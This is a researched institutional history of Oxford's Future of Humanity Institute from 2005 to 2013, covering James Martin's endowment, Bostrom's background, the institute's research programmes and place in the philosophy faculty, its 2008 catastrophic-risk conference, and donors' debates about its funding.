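# The Founding, Funding and Staffing of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2013

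## How the institute was founded in 2005

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied questions about humanity's future, including which dangers could end it and how new technology might change human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, though its researchers also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. Its first funding was a three-year grant, a small part of a much larger gift to the university from James Martin, a writer and entrepreneur in computing. For the first few years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. The institute nonetheless did much to establish the academic study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term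 potential. Bostrom began his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) there as a chapter of another book.

People who worked at the institute give two accounts of its early years. In one, Oxford sheltered work that hardly any other funder or department would have supported. In the other, short grants and academic rules kept pulling researchers away from what they thought mattered most. Some people give both accounts, including Anders Sandberg, who joined in 2006 and stayed until the end. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes an attempt to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressures, but also research on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Sandberg warns that this history is neither unbiased nor complete, which matters because much of the record comes from members. Both accounts go back to the arrangements of 2005, when Oxford took in the group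 with three years of funding.

### A few Oxford terms

An Oxford faculty is roughly what other universities call a department. It consists of the academics in one subject and the administration that runs their teaching, appointments and research grants. A research institute is a group formed around a topic, and it may be part of a faculty. The Future of Humanity Institute was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which handled its hiring and grants, so Bostrom had more freedom in choosing research topics than in hiring staff.

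A fixed-term post is a job with an end date in the contract, usually the date a grant runs out. Research fellows at the institute were salaried researchers, normally in fixed-term posts. Research associates were affiliated with the institute but usually drew a salary elsewhere, so it could have many associates and a tiny payroll. "Fellow" can also mean a member of one of Oxford's colleges, the self-governing bodies that make up the university alongside the faculties. Bostrom was also a fellow in this sense, at St Cross College, from 2005.

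### Bostrom before 2005

Bostrom grew up in Sweden as Niklas Boström. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed him and several former colleagues for *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), a book about people who try to prevent disasters. Ough writes that in 1989 the teenage Bostrom took a library book of nineteenth-century German philosophy to a forest clearing, had something like a revelation about learning, and from then on studied widely and manically at home.

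Bostrom's formal education was almost as wide. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree from Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, then a master's from Stockholm in philosophy and physics. He then spent a year at King's College London, where he studied astrophysics and general relativity and wrote a thesis in computational neuroscience. He received his doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000. He lectured at Yale until 2002 and moved to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2003 on a postdoctoral fellowship from the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. (An earlier magazine piece, Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, puts Bostrom at Oxford by 2001, but the dates at Yale rule that out, and the later book gives 2003.) The fellowship ended in 2005, and the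 new institute was also Bostrom's next job.

While studying for his degrees, Bostrom was also active among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to push human biology and lifespan far beyond their present limits. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community whose members included Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which published a long set of questions and answers on transhumanism under his name.

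Between 1998 and 2003, Bostrom published in both respected philosophy journals and much less established ones. *Mind* published his 1999 paper on the doomsday argument, which uses probability to reason about how long humanity will last. His paper arguing that we may be living in a computer simulation appeared in *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. Both papers were recognisably philosophy, however odd their conclusions. "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) and his first long paper on existential risks (2002) went to the less established journals, but "Astronomical Waste" (2003) appeared in the ethics journal *Utilitas*. Its argument, as Ough summarises it, is that the future could hold so much happiness that any delay in getting there is a loss on an astronomical scale.

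By the time Martin's money arrived, Bostrom had already published on human extinction, machine intelligence, human enhancement and how to reason about one's own place in history. The institute's first research programme covered nearly the same topics.

### James Martin and the size of the gift

Martin was a much richer and more conventional futurist. According to an obituary in The Valley Reporter, he was the only child of a working-class family in Leicestershire, won a scholarship to read physics at Keble College, Oxford, and sat in on lectures by Bertrand Russell and Isaiah Berlin. He joined IBM in 1959 and worked on the first real-time airline reservation systems. He then wrote more than sixty textbooks for a single publisher over twenty years, beginning with *Programming Real-Time Computer Systems* in 1965. *The Wired Society*, written for general readers in the late 1970s, described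 a world of information networks that everyone would use. It was a bestseller and was nominated for a Pulitzer. Martin made more money from lectures to executives and a consulting firm, and settled in Bermuda, eventually on a private island.

There are two broadly compatible accounts of how this money came to Oxford. The first concerns Martin's motive. He rewrote a lecture in light of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave it in Hong Kong the next day, where the first question from the audience was about an IBM operating system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79* (2013), this convinced him to turn from the details of technology to the survival of humanity. The Valley Reporter's obituary dates his concern to around 1990, so the lecture may have been the moment he liked to tell people about rather than when the concern began.

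In *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, a report of the launch for the newspaper *The Independent*, Garner (2005) traced the idea to a meeting in Bermuda three years earlier between Martin and John Hood, who later became head of Oxford as its vice-chancellor. Hood acted on the idea when he arrived in Oxford. By then Martin was already a donor. Times Higher Education had reported his promise of £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, which opened in 2004, and the new gift absorbed it.

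Published figures for the new gift differ by more than £10 million. Garner put it at £60 million, and Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, at £60 million ($100 million). Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* (2010) also gives $100 million, but with £66 million as the sterling figure. Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million.

Exchange rates probably explain most of this spread. The dollar figure hardly varies between accounts, which suggests that $100 million is the figure to rely on. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, converted a second Martin pledge of $50 million to £32.6 million. At that rate, $100 million is £65.2 million, close to the £66 million in the other report of that year. In March 2009, when the pound was weaker, British newspapers had put the same $50 million pledge at £36 million.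 At that rate, the 2005 gift becomes £72 million, which looks very much like the source of "over £70 million". The $150 million in some obituaries is the total of the two gifts.

CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a July 2005 notice from the European Commission's research news service, describes £3 million a year as an "indefinite annual endowment". The phrase is muddled, because an endowment is a capital sum that stays invested while the owner spends the income. The news report *Oxford looks to solve world’s problems* gives £60 million as the endowment and £3 million as the yearly cost of what it pays for. Three million is 5 per cent of sixty million, a normal yearly draw, so the £3 million was the yield on the gift and should not be added to it.

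### A permanent school with temporary institutes

Oxford used this money to set up the James Martin 21st Century School, which became the Oxford Martin School in 2010. The university's press officer told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way", with no real central building. It was closer to a foundation inside the university, which gave Martin's money to groups of researchers and encouraged them to talk to one another.

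CORDIS, drawing on the School's website, described the School as a hub with changeable spokes. The hub was a director, a small administrative staff and about ten James Martin Fellows from inside and outside the university. The spokes were research institutes on different subjects. The first ones included an institute for the future of the mind under the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, an institute of ageing under Sarah Harper and an environmental change institute under Diana Liverman. The School paid for the spokes for three years at a time, based on project outlines with clearly defined objectives. The Institute for Science and Civilisation, which Martin had already been paying for, was exempt from this rule because its job was to bring the others' work together.

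Martin's donation, the biggest in Oxford's history, endowed the School rather than the Future of Humanity Institute. The School could expect £3 million every year for as long as the investments held up, while Bostrom had a grant with an end date and no capital behind it. If the School had divided its whole annual income evenly among ten institutes, the number given in IFTF's *Reinventing the future at Oxford*, a visitor's account on the blog of a Californian forecasting organisation, each would have had £300,000 a year and the hub would have had nothing. Ough describes Bostrom's share as enough for a few people for three years.

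The limit was deliberate, because the gift was meant to start new things, and a School that committed its income to permanent institutes could not have started any more after the first round. Ten years later the Oxford Martin School still described itself as a "kickstarter", and counted it as a success that many of its programmes had grown into institutes with independent funding. This was a reasonable bet for an institute of ageing, since established funders might take over its support, but Bostrom's subject had no such funders in 2005. Sandberg writes that academic funders like to see prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that the institute began with none of them. The limit made it possible for the School to take a chance on the institute, but it also meant that Bostrom would soon have to raise money from people who had not shown any interest.

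The requirement for a project outline may also have mattered. Objectives had to be stated in advance, but Bostrom wanted a group that would change its questions as it learned. It is hard to tell how much the outline constrained anyone in practice.

### How Bostrom got in

Ough gives the fullest account of how a share of the money reached Bostrom, though it relies on memories some twenty years old. It begins with Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to raise human capacities above their normal level. Savulescu told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom went to the university's development office, which raises money from donors, and argued that the plan should have room for this kind of work.

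According to what Ough calls FHI lore, the university liked to seat big donors beside exciting academics, and at one such dinner Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism. An unnamed veteran of the institute said Martin was "blown away". In the magazine version, Ough seats the two side by side but again calls the story lore and warns that the details are hazy. Ough is more careful in the book, where Bostrom insists that there was no single turning point and can no longer recall which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013, and Ough says in a footnote that what remains is a second-hand anecdote.

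Bostrom's inability to place the dinner suggests that there was more than one, and the two had probably talked about these subjects before the money came. No witness supports the story that a single evening settled the matter.

In any case the dinner cannot explain the gift itself. Martin and Hood had been discussing a donation since about 2002, and Savulescu's news was precisely that Martin already planned to give. What Bostrom won was a place in a scheme that was going ahead anyway. The magazine article has the dinner first and the benefaction "some time later", and a quick reader could come away thinking that Bostrom had charmed £70 million out of a billionaire's pocket over the pudding. (Martin was not a billionaire either, as far as anyone has reported.)

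Bostrom's fellowship at the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization may have mattered as much as a chance seat at dinner. The institute was the first thing Martin paid for at Oxford, and Bostrom's curriculum vitae lists a University Fellowship there in 2005 and 2006. It does not give months, so the fellowship could have begun before or after the School launched in June 2005. If it began before, Bostrom was already working inside a Martin-funded institute when the larger sum became available, and would hardly have needed the dinner to come to Martin's attention. Martin also produced a documentary in which Bostrom appears, but it dates from 2006 and so does not help establish who knew whom earlier.

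Martin was receptive to the pitch. At the launch he spoke of "risks and problems which could threaten the future of humanity itself", and the year before he had predicted nanotechnology, gene-based medicine and cheap miniature weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom worked on these topics or closely related ones. But Martin told Garner that the School should look for human solutions and not technological ones, and he chose Oxford partly for that reason. An institute with plans for improving human beings by technical means fits this aim a little awkwardly, though that does not seem to have bothered Martin. By Sandberg's account, he took a special interest in the institute's research and spoke up for it on visits to Oxford.

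Heather Bradshaw-Martin, then at the neighbouring Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, helped Bostrom set up the institute. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of a page from her notebook with a brainstorm of possible names.

### What the institute set out to study

The earliest description of the plan for the Future of Humanity Institute is a single web page, marked as under construction, with the abbreviation OXFHI and a note that Dr. Nick Bostrom was available for media interviews. The institute's stated aim was to "become humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". This was very ambitious for an institute with one director and some vacancies, but Bostrom believed that almost nobody else was trying. The page also lists a more practical aim, to look for points where a moderate investment could bring enormous benefits.

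The first of the institute's four research programmes was on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm on a worldwide scale. It covered what most threatens humanity's survival, how probable such disasters are, what methods are needed to study them, and whether there are cost-effective ways to reduce the risks.

The second, on maximising human potential, covered the use of science and medicine to improve thinking, healthy lifespan, mood and reproductive choice, and how to predict whether an intervention would actually make a life better. A third programme covered the ethics and public perception of enhancement: how people in different cultures judge such changes, whether their judgments are justified, and which biases distort them. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord gave an early answer to the last question in a 2006 paper in *Ethics* on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer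 things as they are merely because they are so.

The last programme, "The impacts of future technologies and human transformation", included molecular manufacturing (building things atom by atom), artificial intelligence and three puzzles that had occupied Bostrom for years. According to the doomsday argument, one's own position in the sequence of all humans who will ever live implies that the end is probably nearer than it seems. According to the simulation argument, we are probably inside a simulation unless nearly all civilisations either die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors or choose not to run them. The Fermi paradox is the absence of any sign of aliens in a universe that appears to have plenty of room for them. All three puzzles offer the hope of learning something about humanity's prospects from very general facts about where we find ourselves.

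Two of the four programmes were about human enhancement, and the plan was to supply background that Bostrom found missing from debates in bioethics. Artificial intelligence, which later made the institute famous, appears only once, as an example. Sandberg and Ough both describe the early years as heavy on the ethics of enhancement. This emphasis predated the European grant for the subject, which arrived in 2006. Enhancement was already half of the programme, and Bostrom had been writing about it since the 1990s.

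The page is also an imperfect record of what Bostrom wanted, because it was a public advertisement for a new part of Martin's School, in a philosophy faculty where bioethics was a familiar subject and extinction was not. Tact may explain some of its emphasis, but there is no draft from before the funding to compare it with.

### Which date counts as the founding

The institute's founding in 2005 involved several events. Garner reported the School's launch on 4 June and placed the donation in the same week. Sandberg came to Oxford for a job interview in July, so there must have been at least a prospect of money for salaries by then. The undated web page describes the institute as newly established, with job advertisements to come "in the near future". That would fit the weeks between the launch and the interview, though the page could be somewhat later if the advertisements were for other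 posts.

The institute's own website appeared in October 2005. A verb had been added to the statement of purpose, and the institute would now be the best effort at "understanding and evaluating" humanity's prospects. Most histories date the founding to November 2005. Members also counted from that month, which is when the publication totals that Sandberg takes from an early institute report begin. No one explains the choice of November, but the likeliest reason is that the grant or Bostrom's directorship formally started then. Sandberg, one of the first hires, began work in January 2006, and the first progress report came out that April.

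The School was no quicker to start. The visitor who wrote for IFTF said it had opened only "this year", apparently meaning 2006. Its first director, Ian Goldin, a former adviser to Nelson Mandela, was new in the job when Times Higher Education published *'The developing world must have a central say on climate change'* (2006) at the end of September. If Bostrom's three years ran from November 2005, ten months of them had passed by then.

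## The institute's place inside Oxford and the case that it sheltered the work

The Future of Humanity Institute belonged to both the Martin School and the Faculty of Philosophy. The School gave it money and colleagues in other subjects, while the Faculty ran its appointments and kept its accounts. Descriptions from the time therefore differ. Bostrom's first web page for the institute presented it as part of the School, while a notice in Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) placed it in the Faculty. The institute's blurb at the back of Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) placed it in both.

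This was the School's normal arrangement. Each of its institutes sat in a university department, and the departments handled employment. Faculty staff interviewed Sandberg in July 2005, in a room named after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He explained some neuroscience, mentioned that he could design websites, and got the job. Grant money also had to reach an account inside the faculty before the institute could spend it.

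So the people who decided to support research on the future of humanity did not control who could be hired to do it. The School's managers had a reason to welcome unusual work, since Martin had paid for it, but the faculty had no such stake in the subject. Sandberg writes that the institute's job within the School was to look out for long-term, overarching issues, while the other institutes took more specific topics.

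### The other Martin project in the faculty

Savulescu, who had told Bostrom about Martin's plans, also got a share of the money. He directed the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, which dealt with stem cells, cloning, artificial reproduction and genetics. The programme's first newsletter, which the James Martin 21st Century School published in June 2006, calls the institute its "fellow James Martin Project at the Philosophy Faculty".

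The two groups shared a two-hour seminar every Tuesday afternoon, where graduate students and visiting professors tried out new work. That summer the topics included the moral status of the embryo and cognitive enhancement. In the autumn one visitor spoke about informed consent in medical research and another gave an overview of the doomsday argument. Earlier sessions had helped shape a book on enhancement that Savulescu and Bostrom were preparing for Oxford University Press.

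They also planned a joint launch conference for October 2006. On 4 October they held a joint party at St Cross, Bostrom's college. According to the James Martin 21st Century School's *BEP Newsletter* (2006), the party was held both to thank those who had got the projects started and to welcome Martin and his wife Lillian, who were in Oxford to publicise his new book. That term Bostrom joined a reading group, the "Parfit Mountaineering Club", which met weekly to discuss *Climbing the Mountain*, a forthcoming book by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Bostrom and Sandberg both lodged in Parfit's house in these years. Sandberg and Savulescu gave two papers together at a bioethics congress in August. In one, they argued that the supposed link between intelligence and unhappiness rests on a misreading of the data.

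Savulescu's programme had its own deputy director, Matthew Liao, and three new research fellows, Mark Sheehan, Steve Clarke and Neil Levy. None of the four belonged to the institute's staff, though the two groups had so much in common that it is easy to confuse them. They gave Bostrom's three researchers at least three more colleagues in the same faculty, funded by the same donor, who were used to arguing about enhancement.

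### Littlegate House

The institute's other close neighbour was the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which dated from 2003. Sandberg writes that the institute incubated "inside and alongside" the Centre for a long time. The Centre's members took a broad view of practical ethics, extending it beyond bedside medical decisions to global policy and the interests of future generations. This helped the institute, which had begun without a home discipline, because it could justify studying human extinction in a philosophy faculty as practical ethics on a large scale.

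The two organisations shared offices in Littlegate House on St Ebbe's Street, a maze-like block full of small university centres. Ough calls it ugly and short of windows. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an occasional visitor, supposedly joked that the lack of windows would make the institute easier for our descendants to simulate. Sandberg, however, remembers enjoying the view of Pembroke College's garden.

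The institute moved downstairs to larger rooms in about 2011 and stayed in the building until 2021. Meanwhile, the School acquired a permanent home in central Oxford and put some of its research teams there. Bostrom's staff met the School's vaccine researchers and climate modellers at events, but worked on the same corridor as ethicists.

### Goldin's "so what?" question

Ian Goldin, the School's first director, wanted research to affect policy. Sandberg recalls that excellent research was not enough under Goldin, and that researchers also had to answer the "so what?" question of how their work could change the world. If they had an answer, the School would gladly support policy outreach anywhere.

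The Oxford Martin School later made this a formal test. Its brochure *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, from about 2014, lists four criteria for judging research teams: the scale of the problem, academic excellence, impact outside academia, and "value add", which includes whether anyone could do the research elsewhere. Goldin may not have applied this exact list in the early years, but in 2008 the School already said that work had to be "original and additional to work done elsewhere" and that it expected the work to have a global impact.

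These questions favoured Bostrom. Hardly anyone else was studying human extinction, so his work clearly added something new, and no problem is larger. He would probably have had a harder time elsewhere. Goldin wrote in the Oxford Martin School's ten-year report that grant-makers had struggled to support interdisciplinary research when he arrived and still did.

The demand for impact eventually suited the faculty as well. British universities have to submit evidence to a national research assessment that their work has had effects beyond academia. Oxford's philosophers submitted *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, which describes Bostrom's work on existential risk. It lists his advice to organisations including the US State Department's Global Futures Forum, the defence company BAE Systems and the insurer Amlin, as well as a BBC article of April 2013 that had 1.2 million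 readers in a day.

The submission claims "considerable impact on policy", but its evidence does not really support this. Nearly everything it lists is an invitation, a lecture, an interview or a readership figure, and it gives no example of a government changing a policy as a result. The submission does show that Oxford's philosophers were willing to present the institute's strange subject as one of their achievements, at least in official paperwork.

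### The argument that Oxford sheltered the work

Few academics in 2005 could have spent their whole working week on human extinction, because they had to lecture, sit on committees and write papers that specialists in their own field would respect. Bostrom's staff did not have to teach and escaped much of the rest, a protection Ough calls a carapace. "It was a little space," Bostrom told him, "where one could focus full-time on these big-picture questions." Sandberg says there were very few planning meetings, and that people mostly met to discuss ideas or present research, often informally. Bostrom compared his researchers to jewels and wanted a setting that would let them work "with the smallest possible number of distractions".

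The argument is strongest for subjects at an early stage. Sandberg describes a cycle in which the institute would pick a neglected topic, show that progress on it was possible, attract good people and then let it go. The first part can take years and produce little by normal academic standards. He says many of the institute's topics once drew "sneers of derision" and later became part of ordinary debate. A researcher who has to win over sceptical specialists every year would probably drop such a topic before it reached that point.

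Martin's advocacy also protected the institute, because a university has good reasons not to ridicule a project its largest donor particularly likes.

Bostrom's 2018 poem "FHI at Oxford" uses humour to make a serious point, that an old university full of odd customs is a good place to be odd. He describes the university as a big creaky wheel with a "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", whose inefficiency nonetheless leaves "spaces and hiding places" where fragile weeds can bloom. He portrays the institute as a tweedy don by day and a superhero by night, and suggests basing it at Oxford because the spandex costumes blend in with the gowns and mortar boards are still in vogue there.

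The philosophy journal Collapse introduced an interview with Bostrom by calling it surprising that Britain's "most traditionalist university by reputation" should host such an institute. Futurists without a university would not have been surprising, and fewer philosophers would have read the interview. Ough makes a similar point about Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had no academic post. When he and Bostrom co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge handbook, his ideas entered academic literature under an Oxford philosopher's name as well as his own.

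There are reasons to discount some of this. Bostrom and Sandberg both stayed until the institute closed, so the arrangement suited them best. The poem is weak evidence about 2006 because it comes from the year of the institute's largest grant, when the thousand emails were easier to laugh about. But both men have also complained at length about the faculty, which makes the credit they do give Oxford more believable.

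### The conference of July 2008

The guest list for a conference on global catastrophic risks, held from 17 to 20 July 2008, gives some more concrete evidence of how useful the institute's connections were. With three salaried researchers, the institute could not have filled the conference alone.

The Future of Humanity Institute's (2008) programme lists twenty-one talks, all in a lecture theatre at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, gave the opening lecture. Over the next three days the audience heard about comets, the influenza pandemic of 1918, nuclear terrorism, insurance, molecular manufacturing, climate change and the long-term fate of the universe. Yudkowsky was the only person to give two talks, but just one of the twenty-one was about AI.

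The institute's own contribution came from Rafaela Hillerbrand, Sandberg and Toby Ord, who spoke about risks with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth. The chance of a mistake in their theory, model or arithmetic is surely much greater than that. The true risk is therefore roughly the calculated figure plus the chance of a mistake multiplied by the chance of disaster if they have made one. The second term can be far larger than the first. The three published the argument in 2010.

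Delegates paid at least part of the cost of the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008), according to its registration page. The fee was £40 for students and more for everyone else, including refreshments and two buffet lunches. Wadham College had rooms for delegates, and a candlelit dinner at St Benet's Hall and an evening's punting were optional extras. The page lists no sponsor, and it is unclear who would have covered any shortfall.

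Several of the speakers had a connection with Martin. Tickell ran the Policy Foresight Programme at the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, whose director, Steve Rayner, also spoke. William Potter directed a Californian centre on nuclear non-proliferation that was named after Martin and collaborated with the School. Others were Bostrom's contacts. The economist Robin Hanson and the insurance specialist Peter Taylor were research associates of the Future of Humanity Institute. James Hughes ran a technology-ethics organisation that Bostrom had co-founded, and Yudkowsky had corresponded with Bostrom since the Extropian days. Many of the other speakers were scientists with no obvious tie to either man. The institute's Oxford affiliation probably mattered more to them, although the subject alone may have attracted them.

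The next day, a Monday, many of the same people attended a policy workshop at the School. Tickell's programme hosted it with the institute. His record lists twenty-eight participants, including Martin and Goldin. Only two were British officials, and both were there to speak. Dan Hamza-Goodacre worked on adapting to climate change at Defra, the environment department, and John Tesh was a deputy director in the part of the Cabinet Office that plans for emergencies.

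Tesh described the National Risk Register, due for publication that August, which ranked the risks likely to arise in the next five years. One participant objected that some of the greatest risks would not occur within five, ten or even fifteen years, and that society would be much less resilient if nobody prepared now. Tesh answered that his office could look further ahead, but that a five-year assessment caught most common risks in good time. That was a fair reply about common risks, but the institute studied other kinds of risk.

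The workshop produced six recommendations to government. These included funding research on the most severe catastrophes of the next ten to fifty years, doing more to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium, and planning for several disasters happening at once. Another, on forecasting, called for prediction markets, expert review and attention to cognitive biases, which sounds very much like Hanson and Bostrom. None of the six was about AI, although Yudkowsky attended.

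Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Oxford University Press published the book on 3 July, two weeks before the conference, where the editors launched it. The book is sometimes treated as a product of the conference, and Oxford's submission to the research assessment describes the meeting as concerned with ideas that were "eventually published" in it. The meeting did produce an informal survey, in which participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. The survey became the institute's first research report, and the workshop record became the second. *New Scientist* and CNN covered the conference. Sandberg claims academic rather than political importance for it, as a milestone in building a community of researchers.

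### What came from Oxford, from Martin and from Bostrom

Some of the shelter that people credit to Oxford came from Martin's money. The institute's researchers could skip teaching because research grants paid their salaries, and a similar grant could have freed them from teaching at many other universities. Oxford's philosophy faculty normally hired people to teach. Martin also gave the institute an advocate and the School's network, and probably brought in some of the more eminent guests of July 2008.

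Bostrom was mostly responsible for the lack of meetings and the tolerance for eccentrics, and in this respect he was sheltering the work from Oxford. Sandberg advises anyone who wants to start a similar institute to put a "protective bubble" around the researchers to keep the university's bureaucracy away from them. One member, whom Sandberg quotes anonymously, doubts that structure mattered much. This person credits a few rare people and their intellectual culture, and thinks that shielding researchers from constraints could help only once the people and culture were in place.

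Savulescu's programme is a useful comparison because it shared the institute's donor, School and faculty. Its members ran a workshop for family doctors on rationing healthcare and planned conferences on infectious disease and the environment. Savulescu told members of parliament that athletes should be free to use safe performance-enhancing drugs. So the focus on human extinction was Bostrom's choice and not a result of the arrangement. But Oxford seems to have been fairly relaxed about provocative work in general, since a newspaper reader in 2006 would probably have found Savulescu's views on doping and embryos more objectionable than anything Bostrom was saying about comets.

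Oxford gave the institute a reputation and good neighbours. The institute's 2008 blurb drew on that reputation, citing the faculty's top rating in the national research assessment, a ranking that put Oxford's applied ethics in the highest group in the English-speaking world, and an internal university review that had called the institute's output "impressive". Only the review was about the institute's own work. A three-year-old group with a handful of staff could not have earned the other two itself, but could cite them because it was part of the philosophy faculty.

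## The case that short funding and academic rules pulled the work off course

People who praise the protection Oxford gave the institute also describe the drawbacks of belonging to the faculty. Sandberg calls the early years "a funding-constrained period". He says members felt "strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", meaning papers that an established discipline or an appointment panel would recognise as research.

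In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom said its research agenda would be "opportunistic". It would favour questions that researchers could analyse and where new insights would most help humanity to navigate its future. A change of topic was therefore not a failure in itself. The complaint is that funders and academic conventions, rather than these criteria, sometimes determined the topic.

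### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. The institute had little unrestricted money, meaning money it could spend on any of its work.
2. Other funders paid for topics they already recognised, and wanted deliverables in return, meaning papers, reports or workshops promised in advance.
3. Appointment panels judged candidates by the standards of established disciplines.
4. The institute was so small that each of these demands took a large share of its working time.

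If all four are true, effort probably went to subjects that the institute's own members thought less important.

Unrestricted money remained scarce. In November 2012 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's academic project manager, told a prospective donor that unassigned funds were covering Sandberg and another research fellow, Stuart Armstrong, until the institute could secure grants for them. Sandberg had worked there for nearly seven years by then. In his history, he concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

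Most of the evidence on what other funders wanted dates from later years. *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015) records what Bostrom told Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that later became the institute's largest funder. He said that research with near-term uses would probably get funded anyway, while more peculiar problems, such as those that arise only with human-level AI, were more likely to be neglected. He was talking about AI safety in 2015. The institute's subjects were more obscure in 2006, so the problem was presumably worse then.

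Bostrom also complained about the length of grant applications. When he suggested to an official at a funding agency that longer forms might not lead to better decisions, the official replied that sister agencies asked for twice as much. The official explained that agencies did this so they could point to a rigorous process if criticised.

Bostrom's early work on the doomsday argument had appeared in a leading philosophy journal, but his early work on superintelligence had not. Niel Bowerman, a later assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough adds that the pressure to publish in traditional ways fell over time, which implies that it was heavier at the start. Research fellows on short contracts also had a reason to write conventional papers even if nobody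 at Oxford insisted on them, because they would soon need another job, quite possibly in an ordinary philosophy department.

The institute had a director and three salaried researchers, so one person's project occupied a quarter of the group. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* shows that such demands began early. Sandberg arrived in January 2006, had built a website for ENHANCE, the European project on enhancement, by early March, and was helping to organise its workshop in May. Staff also had to write grant applications. When Armstrong was asked in 2012 what the institute would do with more money, his answer included freeing staff from writing applications and from "slavishly following the requirements" of their current grants. He thought this would probably mean more work on AI risk.

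### The exchange on LessWrong

The best testimony from the period is a short 2011 comment on LessWrong, a group blog co-sponsored by the institute about rationality and the dangers of AI. Sandberg quotes the comment in a footnote without naming its author. Some LessWrong readers gave money to the Singularity Institute, an independent American non-profit working on AI risk, and wanted to know whether Oxford would make better use of the money.

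The discussion began with a post called *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, and the comments about the Future of Humanity Institute date from 9 June. The post's author had spent an evening at a "Rationality Minicamp" with others, trying to estimate how much good a donated dollar could do. They put the risk from AI at 10 per cent. They also supposed that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade a further 30 per cent of AI researchers to take safety seriously. Each dollar would then reduce the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × 100,000), or three in a billion. The post converts this into a little over two expected lives saved per dollar, counting only the seven billion people then alive. (It is actually about twenty-one.)

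Other readers quickly found flaws in the model. Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who cares about safety may still have no idea how to build a safe AI. That still left the question of who could turn donations into good papers. Carl Shulman, who had written papers with both Bostrom and Sandberg, suggested the Oxford institute, where about $200,000 would pay for a postdoctoral researcher for two years, including overheads and travel. Another commenter doubted that this was good value, arguing that only Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to be working on AI risk, so surely much less than half of any extra money would go to it.

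The comment that Sandberg quotes answered this by attributing much of the "dispersion" to a "lack of unrestricted funds (and lack of future funding guarantees)". Without enough private money, the writer said, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing some work less relevant to the problems the institute most wanted to study. The writer added that it would be a pity if possible donors then held that work against the institute.

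Bostrom wrote the passage. Kaj_Sotala (2011) quoted it and named him in the comments on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a comparison of the two organisations posted on LessWrong that September. The "we" therefore meant the institute, and Bostrom, as its director, was speaking for it to potential funders.

The doubter then asked what fraction of unrestricted donations would go to research that someone with the Singularity Institute's typical views would find highly relevant. Bostrom replied, "A high fraction," and said that he and those donors probably wanted the same things studied. But he added that the fraction also depended on whom he could recruit, and he described an awkward choice between a weaker researcher with a long record in the area and a slightly stronger one who might switch to something irrelevant.

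Shulman thought such wandering was common, and said some hires had done essentially nothing relevant to existential risk. He guessed that it took two or three hires to get one researcher as useful as Sandberg or Ord, though the useful ones tended to stay. At $200,000 a hire, each useful researcher would cost $400,000 to $600,000.

### The donors' complaint

Bostrom was describing a circular problem. Private donors held back because the institute did irrelevant work, and it did that work to win the academic grants it needed because private donors held back. This could certainly happen to a sincere organisation, but a group whose researchers simply had other interests would look much the same to a donor outside it. Shulman pointed out that donors could fund a post specifically on machine intelligence and watch what its holder produced. That money would also have been restricted, but to work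 Bostrom already wanted to do.

The complaint came up again in September, when a reader named David Althaus objected in the discussion of Kaj_Sotala's comparison that several members of the institute did not seem focused on existential risk at all. His main example was Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher of mind who had written about John Locke's answer to Molyneux's problem, the question of whether a man born blind who gained his sight could tell a cube from a sphere by looking. Althaus thought Mandelbaum was a research associate, and Kaj_Sotala pointed out that associates drew no salary from the institute. But Shulman replied that Mandelbaum had been a paid postdoctoral researcher.

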